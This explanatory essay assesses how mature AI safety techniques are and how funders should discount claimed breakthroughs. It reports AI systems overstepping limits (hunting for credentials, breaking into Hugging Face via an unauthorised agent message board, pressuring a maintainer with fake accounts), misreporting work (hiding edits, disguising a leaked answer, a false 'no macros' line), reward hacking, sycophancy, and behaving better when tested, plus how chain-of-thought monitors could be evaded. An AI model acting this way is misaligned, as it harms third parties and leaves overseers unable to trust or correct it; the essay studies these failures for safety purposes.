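Readers questioned the method when the team summarised its work in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Richard Ren and colleagues, 2024). One commenter, shash42, argued that the correlations describe the history of AI models more than the benchmarks. Newer models may be both more capable and safer because their developers also applied more safety research to them. If developers began to use unlearning on their best models, the negative correlation for hazardous knowledge could turn positive. Someone could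 also change a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

The author adamk agreed that the correlations don't show causation and depend on which models and tests researchers choose, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that larger models will not solve. He also largely accepted another commenter's point, from nostalgebraist, that correlation ignores the size of the change. If scores barely differ between weak and strong models, nobody can use them to advertise a big advance, even if the rankings match closely.

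Comparing one model with and without a technique avoids much of the problem, since it shows what the technique added. OpenAI's anti-deception study and the unlearning experiments both did this, so a newer model's greater capability can't explain their results. Ren and colleagues support such comparisons but doubt they are enough, because companies start using a benchmark to compare different models once it becomes popular.

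Later research broadly supports the warning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability, sometimes negatively, than with rankings on other benchmarks for the same safety concept. In BBQ, a bias benchmark, a model might be told only that Maria and John go to the gym together and then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, so a model may fail because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias, yet it is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

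Safety benchmarks that share a name may also measure different things. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often had little in common, although they note that a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. A shared test format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that their designers overlook methods safety engineers have used for decades. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that tests of AI agents cover many risks but lack "methodological maturity".

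*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for agents and found a more mixed relationship with capability. More capable models were better at ordinary tasks, but among the first 21 models they were also more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and good behaviour in those scenarios was −0.44, but it weakened to −0.16 when the team included 40 models, which supports shash42's point that the choice of models matters.

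The same audit found that a careless scoring rule can reward a model with no judgement at all. One benchmark asks models to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and combines precision and recall into a score called F1. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69

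That program would have beaten five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a less capable model can get a better safety score.

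## What developers use on the models they release

A developer can easily publish a high safety score, whatever the score measures. Adopting a technique takes more work, because engineers have to run it on a model with a launch date and somebody has to act on the result. Adoption is therefore separate evidence of maturity, and a technique that affects release decisions has passed a practical test that most published methods never face. But use doesn't prove that a technique works, since a company may keep a weak one because it has nothing better or because using it looks responsible in a public report.

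### Learning from human feedback

The safety technique with the best record of adoption is learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues described it in June 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write as a formula, such as a good backflip. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to score clips so that the scores predicted these choices:

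chance that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. The robot then trained to earn high scores from the reward model, which could score far more clips than people had time to watch. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

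| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots and Atari games | June 2017 | – |
| First language models trained this way | September 2019 | 2 years 3 months |
| Summaries that people preferred to human-written ones | September 2020 | 1 year |
| InstructGPT, which became the default model for OpenAI's business customers | January 2022 | 1 year 4 months |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 10 months |

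The whole process took five years and five months. The first wait was the longest, partly because few language models in 2017 were good enough to be worth training this way. The 2019 experiments used GPT-2, which OpenAI announced that February.

By the end of 2022, training with human feedback was close to mature for one job, making language models follow ordinary instructions in a way people like. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. For the full-sized model, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Anthropic, Google and Meta also trained models with human feedback, so the technique worked outside the group that invented it.

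Reinforcement learning from human feedback never solved the harder problem of making a model behave well when people can't tell good work from bad. OpenAI described an early failure in 2017. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering after the company gave more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's Superalignment plan was meant to address the same weakness.

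This case can't be used to estimate how often such declarations prove right, because it was included only because the technique succeeded. Even here, a funder who believed the 2022 claim that human feedback "aligns" language models would have been right about everyday helpfulness but wrong about honesty when nobody can check it.

### The audit of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers began using interpretability in release testing more recently. Anthropic used it in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, four months before MIT Technology Review's award. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, describes in unusual detail what interpretability contributed.

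Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners, for defending important software. It limited access largely because ordinary tests had shown that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Interpretability did contribute to an earlier decision about whether Anthropic's own staff could use the model widely. For the first time, the company kept a new model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. In one check, the team repeated the behavioural tests while suppressing the model's internal signals of test awareness. The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Staff began using the model on February 24.

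The check missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic found only by monitoring internal use. Early versions searched a computer's memory for credentials they were not supposed to have, and one hid its unauthorised edits from a project's change history. Anthropic explains that its automated auditor had trouble imitating very long work sessions, and that the worst behaviour was too rare to show up in a small sample.

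#### Awareness of being tested

To estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser to put the model's internal activity just before each reply into words. An AI grader then looked for descriptions that mentioned a test. After scenarios that openly discussed evaluation were removed, 7.6 percent of turns showed signs of awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4 percent showed ambiguous signs. About 29 percent of conversations showed signs of unspoken awareness. In 465 transcripts of real coding work, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed any signs of awareness.

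Anthropic also built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without a statement that it was a test. The company called the probe "somewhat noisy" and found that it agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so at least one tool must have been wrong fairly often. Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both tools flagged, but some of these were obviously artificial. In one, the model was a shopping assistant on a criminal website, and the user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. A verbaliser could identify this as a test from the subject alone.

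Anthropic learned more by suppressing the signals of test awareness in an earlier version of the model. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model helped more often with harmful requests, but stayed below the normal rate for two previous Claude models. Anthropic concluded that the awareness it had found did not undermine its overall assessment of the model. The finding supported a decision but did not change one. Interpretability was still useful, because a monitor that read only the model's words would have missed most of the awareness.

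#### Over-aggressive actions

Anthropic used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study why early versions of a model sometimes forced their way past obstacles. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it had no signing credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched files and running programs for credentials, and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. SAE features linked to security risks and unsafe code were active during the search.

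When the researchers turned down the feature for unsafe code, the model stopped searching for credentials and worked by ordinary means. Turning the feature up strongly also made the searching rarer, because the model refused the task as unsafe. In other situations, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common and a larger one made it less common. Anyone using the feature to control a model would have to find the right level for each situation.

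Also unexpectedly, amplifying patterns for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less before acting and made destructive actions more likely. Amplifying frustration made destructive actions less likely.

Anthropic adjusted its training several times with such behaviour in mind, but does not credit the SAE study with those changes. The researchers had trouble tracing the behaviour to general internal mechanisms. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data for key phrases and commands worked better, and it found examples that had directly rewarded similar behaviour.

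#### The leaked answer

In a third case, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search and saw the answer. It submitted the leaked number without saying so and widened the margin of error so the result would not look suspicious.

The verbaliser described the model as trying to "avoid looking like I knew the ground truth", but the model had already written that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A person or a second model reading the written reasoning would have caught the cover-up. The SAE usefully showed that no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the model found the answer by accident.

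Anthropic reports other cases in which the written reasoning revealed less. A model instructed to avoid macros used them anyway, then added an unused line to its code stating that it had used none. The verbaliser described this as a trick to fool a grader, a motive the model never wrote down. This helped to explain the misconduct, but anyone who read the code could already see that the statement was false.

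#### Screening transcripts during training

The clearest example of an SAE leading to a change in training came from routine screening. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception and cheating, and flagged training transcripts on which a feature was more active than on 99 percent of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts, and researchers read the most worrying ones. In one, a fault in the training setup had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead while a feature for guilt was active. Anthropic says it sometimes corrected training problems that this screening found.

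Such screening needs a second filter because serious misconduct is rare. Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts of internal coding sessions. If the first filter flagged 1 percent of a million transcripts, staff would have to check 10,000 of them to find at most one clear cover-up.

| Use of interpretability | What Anthropic learned | Did it change a decision? | Would a simpler method have served? |
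|---|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser and probe for test awareness | The model often recognised tests silently | No, but it supported Anthropic's confidence in other tests | Not for finding unspoken awareness |
| SAE study of aggressive actions | Features for risk were active, and calmer states led to more damage | None reported | Partly; text search found some causes in the training data |
| Verbaliser on the leaked answer | The model was avoiding suspicion | None reported | Yes, reading the written reasoning |
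| SAE screening of training | Some training tasks were faulty or rewarded shortcuts | Yes, some corrections to training | Unknown |

The last entry is unknown because Anthropic did not publish a direct comparison. A separate review, in which Claude summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts from their text alone, also found serious problems. In about 0.05 percent of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions, usually to download data that would shorten its task.

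### What newer models rely on

By November 2026 Anthropic was selling its strongest public model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. They rely on classifiers, separate systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, and no other safety technique affects who can use a model as directly.

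Classifiers can also flag harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company temporarily accepted a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to fix this problem. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is encouraging but weaker than evidence that none exists.

Some of this screening uses a model's internal activity. In January 2026 Anthropic described a system that begins with a linear probe on Claude's activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The same month, János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* that their work had informed probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The team had to redesign the probes because earlier designs failed when a harmful request was buried in a very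 long text. Probes, which Nanda called simple and boring, are now used in products, while SAEs are still mostly confined to research.

Anthropic's audits now include regular interpretability scores. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. The score reached the threshold in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The 29 percent figure for Mythos Preview came from a different method, so it can't be combined with these figures to show a trend. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed behaviour, or whether it made the model act better or worse.

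*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured that effect directly and with much less effort, in an experiment that took a couple of days. Models were given a task with a tempting shortcut, then the same task with one added line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the added line, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment relied on one artificial task, and a model might also read the added line as a hint to behave. Even so, it showed the direction and size of the effect, which the interpretability score did not.

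OpenAI relies more on monitoring its models' written reasoning. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it lists stricter isolation, an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its chains of thought. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models.

Forkast attributes this to a design that does more of its processing in a form people can't read. It also reports that the model's "controllability" score, which measures how well a model can shape its written reasoning as instructed, rose from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent. Forkast treats the rise as an improvement, but it is bad for monitoring, because a model that can shape its reasoning could also keep incriminating steps out of it. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025,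 Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of reasoning but warned that models might later reason in ways people can't monitor.

None of these techniques determines by itself whether a model is released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims. The alignment assessment, which includes the interpretability work, is one of four pieces of support for the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Other claims rest on monitoring, isolation and the limits of what models can do in secret. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the final step is mostly judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he calls Anthropic's risk ratings "a function of vibes", though he adds that this usually leads to good decisions and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

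### Two failures in July 2026

Two incidents in the same month tested some of these techniques outside a laboratory's own exercises. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The incident is evidence about the model's training, which was supposed to prevent such conduct without any filter. The test ran with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off, so it does not show whether those safeguards would have stopped the attack. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

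Anthropic had reported a relevant warning from interpretability a month earlier. The model's system card said that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. The institute's later experiments, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), were consistent with this. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, but telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less. Asking the model directly therefore gave much the same evidence as the interpretability tools, and neither prevented the attack.

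The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less and said more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they recognized the test.

In the other incident, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

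Isolation, one of the oldest and simplest safeguards in computing, clearly failed. Whatever monitoring OpenAI had in place did not stop the attack in time, though METR could still study the agents' reasoning afterwards. OpenAI later promised "stricter isolation" and "universal monitoring", which suggests it had found gaps in both.

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a very difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its product safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, but how much a score of zero shows depends on the number of attempts. A model that never fails in 100 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 3 percent. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System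 Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Anthropic also became more cautious. In April it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as very low. After disclosures about incidents, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating one step, to "low".

### Doubts inside the companies

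Some of the people who know these techniques best don't trust them to make the next models safe. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

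OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Neither company claimed in its reply that existing techniques are good enough for those models.

Employees who speak anonymously to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, so Mills can't show how common the doubts are. But these employees can see unpublished test results, and they have financial reasons to want a successful release. Their doubts also concern models more capable than those on sale, and a technique that works today may be inadequate for the more capable models.

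### Six techniques on the readiness scale

The table places six techniques on the TRL scale, which runs from a basic principle (1) to proven operation (9). Each level applies only to the job named beside it. The levels are estimates, and most could reasonably be one level higher or lower.

| Technique | Job | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Making a chatbot follow ordinary instructions | 9 | Several companies have used it in products for years |
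| Classifiers, including linear probes | Blocking dangerous requests | 8 | Public release of the strongest models depends on them, but attackers keep adapting |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Catching misconduct that a model writes about | 7 | OpenAI uses it throughout its internal work, but its newer model is harder to monitor |
| SAEs | Choosing training transcripts for people to read | 6 | They led to corrections at Anthropic, which has not published how many problems they missed |
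| Activation verbalisers | Detecting unspoken awareness of a test | 5 | They are part of real audits, but no outside team has checked Anthropic's version against known answers |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model anyone can download | 3 | Brief retraining recovered most of the knowledge |

SAEs arguably qualify for level 7, because Anthropic used them on a real training run. They are at 6 here because a screening tool has to find most of the problems it screens for, and a few successes can't show that SAEs do. For directly controlling a model's behaviour, they would still rank at 3 or 4, the level they reached with the Golden Gate demonstration in 2024.

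Chain-of-thought monitoring will drop if developers adopt designs that reason mostly out of sight, at least until they show again that it works.

### The January award, eleven months on

The modest claim in MIT Technology Review's award has held up well. Researchers have had more than "a glimpse" of how models work, and Anthropic now regularly uses interpretability in its audits.

The stricter claim is that interpretability can find the cause of an unwanted behaviour well enough to correct it. It has a few individual successes, the best of which used natural language autoencoders to trace Claude Opus 4.6's Russian reply to faulty training examples. But the claim also requires a comparison with cheaper methods and an outside team that chooses its own cases on leading public models. Outsiders can't run these tools on Claude, GPT or Gemini because the companies don't release the parameters.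 On Qwen, which anyone can download, Donnelly and colleagues found that three of the methods often failed to detect silent test awareness. With five weeks left before the January 12 deadline, the stricter claim will almost certainly fail.

Chain-of-thought monitoring, the other technique in the award, was more useful than interpretability at the start of the year and still is, but its prospects have worsened while those of interpretability have improved. If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will need another way to see what a model is doing, and interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity, are the obvious candidates. Interpretability would then become more important, but that wouldn't make it more reliable.

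## How far a funder should discount a declaration

Funders rarely get eleven months to watch how an award holds up, and usually have to decide with little more than the declaration and the record of earlier declarations. That record may justify more pessimistic estimates of how likely the technique is to work, how much it would help and how soon it will arrive. A funder who merges these three estimates can easily count the same doubt twice.

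### Choosing the reference class

| Past cases | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review's picks, 2001 to 2005 | Over $10 billion in sales by 2015 | 10% |
| The same picks | Over $1 billion in sales by 2015 | 30% |
| Entries with a stated date on its later lists | In ordinary use by that date | 20% (1 of 5) |
| Medical promises in leading journals | A licensed treatment after about 20 years | 5% |
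| Medical promises that reached a randomised trial | A licensed treatment after about 20 years | 19% |
| Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing and communication | A panel judged the forecast correct | About 80% |
| Published defences against manipulated inputs | Held when experts attacked them | 6% |

The rates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Kahn and Wiener predicted that certain capabilities would exist, and any invention that supplied one made them right. A declaration about a safety technique is about one particular method. If developers learn to detect harmful requests with linear probes instead of SAEs, a forecast that they would find some way to do it still comes true. A funder can therefore use the 80 percent rate to judge whether anyone will solve a problem, but it is far too high for judging whether one proposed solution will work.

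The magazine's picks were mostly particular technologies, but $10 billion in sales is a much stricter standard than maturity. The medical cohort has the best design. Because safety techniques are cheap to test, its 19 percent rate is more relevant than its 5 percent rate, though probably still too high.

A funder could reasonably start by assuming a 10 to 30 percent chance that, within about five years, a newly announced technique will do a specific job reliably and at an acceptable cost outside the group that invented it. This range is based on judgement rather than calculation. An estimate below 10 percent would ignore how cheaply researchers can test and install software, while one above 30 percent would require evidence that safety techniques do better than almost every other group of announced methods, which the re-tests don't provide.

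Some techniques fall outside this range. If someone will try to defeat the technique, the 6 percent rate for published defences is a better guide. At the other extreme, a technique that already works in a real product is more like the weapons programmes that began with proven technology, which on average finished almost on schedule.

A range also lets the funder check whether the choice of reference class matters. A grant breaks even when the chance of success equals this ratio:

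break-even chance = cost of the grant ÷ value of the technique if it matures

Suppose a grant costs £1 million. If the mature technique would be worth £12 million to the funder's aims, the break-even chance is about 8 percent, and the grant is worthwhile anywhere in the range. If it would be worth £2 million, the break-even chance is 50 percent and the funder should decline. At £4 million it is 25 percent, which falls inside the range. Arguing about the reference class won't settle the £4 million case, so the funder should look for better evidence about the technique itself.

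### Updating on an independent re-test

The best such evidence is a comparison with the simplest existing method, run by people who didn't invent the technique. Suppose a funder starts at 20 percent. Suppose also that a technique that will mature beats the baseline 70 percent of the time, and one that won't beats it 20 percent of the time. These inputs are illustrative. Of 100 such techniques, 20 will mature, and 14 of those win the comparison. Of the other 80, 16 also win. Bayes' rule gives the share of winners that will mature:

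chance after a win = (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.14 ÷ 0.30 = 47 percent

chance after a loss = (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.06 ÷ 0.70 = 9 percent

A win is 3.5 times as probable if the technique will mature as if it won't (a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.2). The table applies the same test to the whole range of starting estimates.

| Starting estimate | After a win | After a loss |
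|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 4% |
| 20% | 47% | 9% |
| 30% | 60% | 14% |

If a technique passes one good test, a pessimist who started at 10 percent should move almost to where an optimist started. Such a test can therefore matter as much as the choice of reference class.

Beating a weak baseline is weaker evidence that a technique will mature. SAEs, for example, looked much better when Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with a weaker probe. If half of the techniques that won't mature can beat a weak baseline, the chance that a technique that beats it will mature is only 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.40), or 26 percent.

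A second win would raise 47 percent to 75 percent only if the two tests were independent. Tests that share researchers, models or data can also share mistakes, as the two best-known comparisons of SAEs with probes might have.

The funder should not adjust its estimate again for the announcement itself. Every case in the reference classes was also announced, so the starting estimate already includes whatever evidence an announcement provides.

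### Picking the largest claim

A funder who picks the application with the largest claimed benefit out of thirty is selecting for overestimation as well as merit. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the winning option will, on average, deliver less than estimated even if nobody exaggerates.

The blogger lukeprog quotes a textbook example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Three projects are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that project overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. With 30 projects, the highest estimate averages about 2. A longer list of applicants therefore calls for a larger discount on the winner's estimate.

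The effect is weaker when the projects differ in quality, because quality then has more influence on which one gets the highest estimate, but it doesn't weaken as quickly as Smith and Winkler first thought. They simulated three options whose true values lay one unit apart and reported an average disappointment of 0.22. An error in the simulation had made that figure too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it to 0.54. The option with the highest estimate was the best one 73 percent of the time, so choosing it was still sensible, but the buyer should have expected less than its estimate.

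Their remedy is to combine each claim with what the funder would have expected before reading it. If both the true benefits and the errors follow bell curves, the formula is:

revised benefit = prior mean + weight × (claim − prior mean)

weight = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

The spread is the standard deviation of true benefits among similar techniques, and the error is the standard deviation of the claim's error. Suppose an applicant claims a benefit of 10 with an error of 4, and similar techniques have a mean benefit of 2 with a spread of 2. Squaring the spread and the error gives a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 0.2, so the revised benefit is 2 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6. The funder has discounted the claim by nearly two-thirds without assuming that the applicant was dishonest.

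If three applicants claim benefits of 10, 8 and 6 with the same error, their revised benefits are 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8. The order stays the same because the formula moves every claim the same fraction of the way toward the same mean. A funder who has already decided to back exactly one of them, at equal cost, would make the same choice without the discount.

The discount does change the decision in several common situations:

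- **The claims differ in reliability.** A claim of 6 with an error of 1 has a weight of 0.8 and a revised benefit of 5.2, which beats the 3.6 left from the noisy claim of 10.
- **The funder can decline.** If the money could buy a benefit of 4 elsewhere, a claim of 10 looks like a bargain, but 3.6 does not.
- **The costs differ.** Suppose the applicant who claims 10 wants £3 million and the one who claims 6 wants £2 million. Before the discount, the larger project offers more per million, 3.3 against 3.0. Afterwards the smaller one does, 1.4 against 1.2.

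A commenter on lukeprog's post gives an example of the first situation. Ten boxes have labels estimating how many gold coins they hold. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine labels can be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than the box labelled 50 holds.

Other commenters asked where the prior mean and spread should come from, and lukeprog's post doesn't include an answer. No database records the true benefits of past safety techniques. The funder has to guess both the mean and the spread from re-tests, so it makes sense to try several values. With a prior spread of 4 instead of 2, the same claim of 10 shrinks only to 6.

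The formula also assumes that claims are right on average, which favours applicants. If claims of a certain kind are 3 points too high on average, the funder should subtract 3 before applying the weight, which leaves 3.0 in the first example. But a funder who has already made a specific adjustment should be careful about adding a general one. GiveWell, which ranks charities, multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, largely because the evidence comes from follow-ups of one experiment. A full correction for the optimiser's curse on top of that would count some of that doubt twice.

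### What lateness costs

Some techniques are useful whenever they arrive. Others have a deadline, such as the release of a model too capable for existing safeguards. Their expected value depends on timing as well as success:

expected value = chance it ever works × (chance on time × value on time + chance late × value late)

Suppose a technique has a 40 percent chance of ever working. If it does work, it has a 50 percent chance of being ready within four years and a 50 percent chance of being ready later. It is worth 100 points if it meets a four-year deadline and 20 points if it misses it, because a late technique could still help with later models. Its expected value is then 0.4 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20), or 24 points. Without a deadline, it would be 0.4 × 100, or 40 points.

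If AI advances faster and the deadline is only two years away, the technique has just a 25 percent chance of being ready in time. Its expected value drops to 0.4 × (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20), or 16 points, although the technique itself has not changed. A modest alternative worth 40 points, with a 60 percent chance of working and no chance of being late, has an expected value of 24 points under either deadline. That equals the ambitious technique's expected value under the long deadline and exceeds it by 8 points under the short one.

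A funder should first correct the team's own estimate of when the technique will be ready. If the project overran as much as the average NASA programme, work promised in three years would take more than five years starting from readiness level 4, but only about three years and seven months from level 6. For a funder with a four-year deadline, the technique's current readiness therefore matters more than the date its inventors announce.

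A funder can also double-count the risk of delay. The 20 percent rate for the magazine's dated entries already includes late arrivals as failures, so a funder who starts from that rate should not subtract more for delay. The example gives the same figure, since a 40 percent chance of ever working multiplied by a 50 percent chance of being on time is a 20 percent chance of working by the deadline.

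### Whether a few large successes justify the risk

Investors often accept that most of their projects will fail because one large success can pay for the rest. According to the market sizes Funk collected for the magazine's early picks, the 21 technologies with sales below $1 billion sold at most about $8.4 billion in total, while data mining alone sold more than ten times as much.

A large potential payoff can justify funding a long shot, but it doesn't justify raising the estimated chance of success. If ten equal grants each have a 10 percent chance of success, and a success returns 30 times the cost of one grant, the funder gets back three times the total spent on average. Each grant's chance of success is still 10 percent, and the payoff belongs in the calculation as a separate number.

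A funder should discount the claimed payoff separately, because any estimate that a technique would prevent a catastrophe has a very large error, and the optimiser's curse is worst when errors are large. But if a few techniques are many times better than the rest, the formula, which assumes a bell curve, shrinks the best claims too much. A funder who suspects this should look for early evidence of an unusually large effect, such as a wide margin over a strong baseline, before exempting any claim from the discount.

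The portfolio must also be large enough. If ten independent grants each have a 10 percent chance of success, there is still a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none succeeds. Grants for variations of one method are not independent, so a funder who had backed ten SAE projects in 2024 would have been closer to making one large bet than ten separate ones.

### Whether money makes its own success

Base rates describe how past ideas fared with the support they received. Most of the 74 medical promises without a published randomised trial may have lacked a sponsor rather than merit, and a grant might have changed that. Discounting declarations heavily could therefore be self-fulfilling, since techniques that nobody funds will not mature.

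What matters to the funder is the difference the grant makes:

value of the grant = (chance with the grant − chance without it) × value of the technique

A grant might raise a neglected technique's chance of success from 5 to 20 percent. If a technique already has a 60 percent chance because three large companies are developing it, the same grant might add only one percentage point. A declaration of a breakthrough often attracts other funding, so even a true one may be a reason to spend less.

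Heavy funding does not always make a technology mature. Funk's later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, reports that US government funding for nuclear fusion had passed $30 billion without producing any electricity. Nanotechnology had received more than $20 billion. The US National Science Foundation had predicted a $1 trillion market for it by 2015, but when Funk wrote, sales of the most hyped materials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, were far below $5 billion a year.

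The same essay shows how scepticism can go wrong. Funk also listed AI and electric cars among the technologies with inflated expectations, citing the losses of DeepMind and Tesla. Tesla has since made large profits, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than superforecasters expected. Early losses turned out to be poor evidence about technologies that were improving fast, and Funk himself had recommended watching such improvement.

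The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument for tolerating optimism. He writes in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* that organisations often prefer overconfident managers because such managers push their teams harder when work falls behind, and so deliver more overall. If he is right, a team may do better work when it believes in its deadline. The funder can still plan for a later date without telling the team to slow down.

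### Whether AI has made the old delays obsolete

The strongest objection in 2026 is that AI systems now do much of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. By that index, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

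IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that Claude did most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but none of it was fully autonomous.

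The share of tasks that Claude led, 26 percent, doesn't show how much faster research became. If the tasks took equal time and had to happen one after another, and those Claude led took no time, research would run 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times as fast, provided nothing else changed. Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, which would raise the figure, but people must still check what it produces, which would lower it. The estimate is also less certain because one Claude model graded another's contribution.

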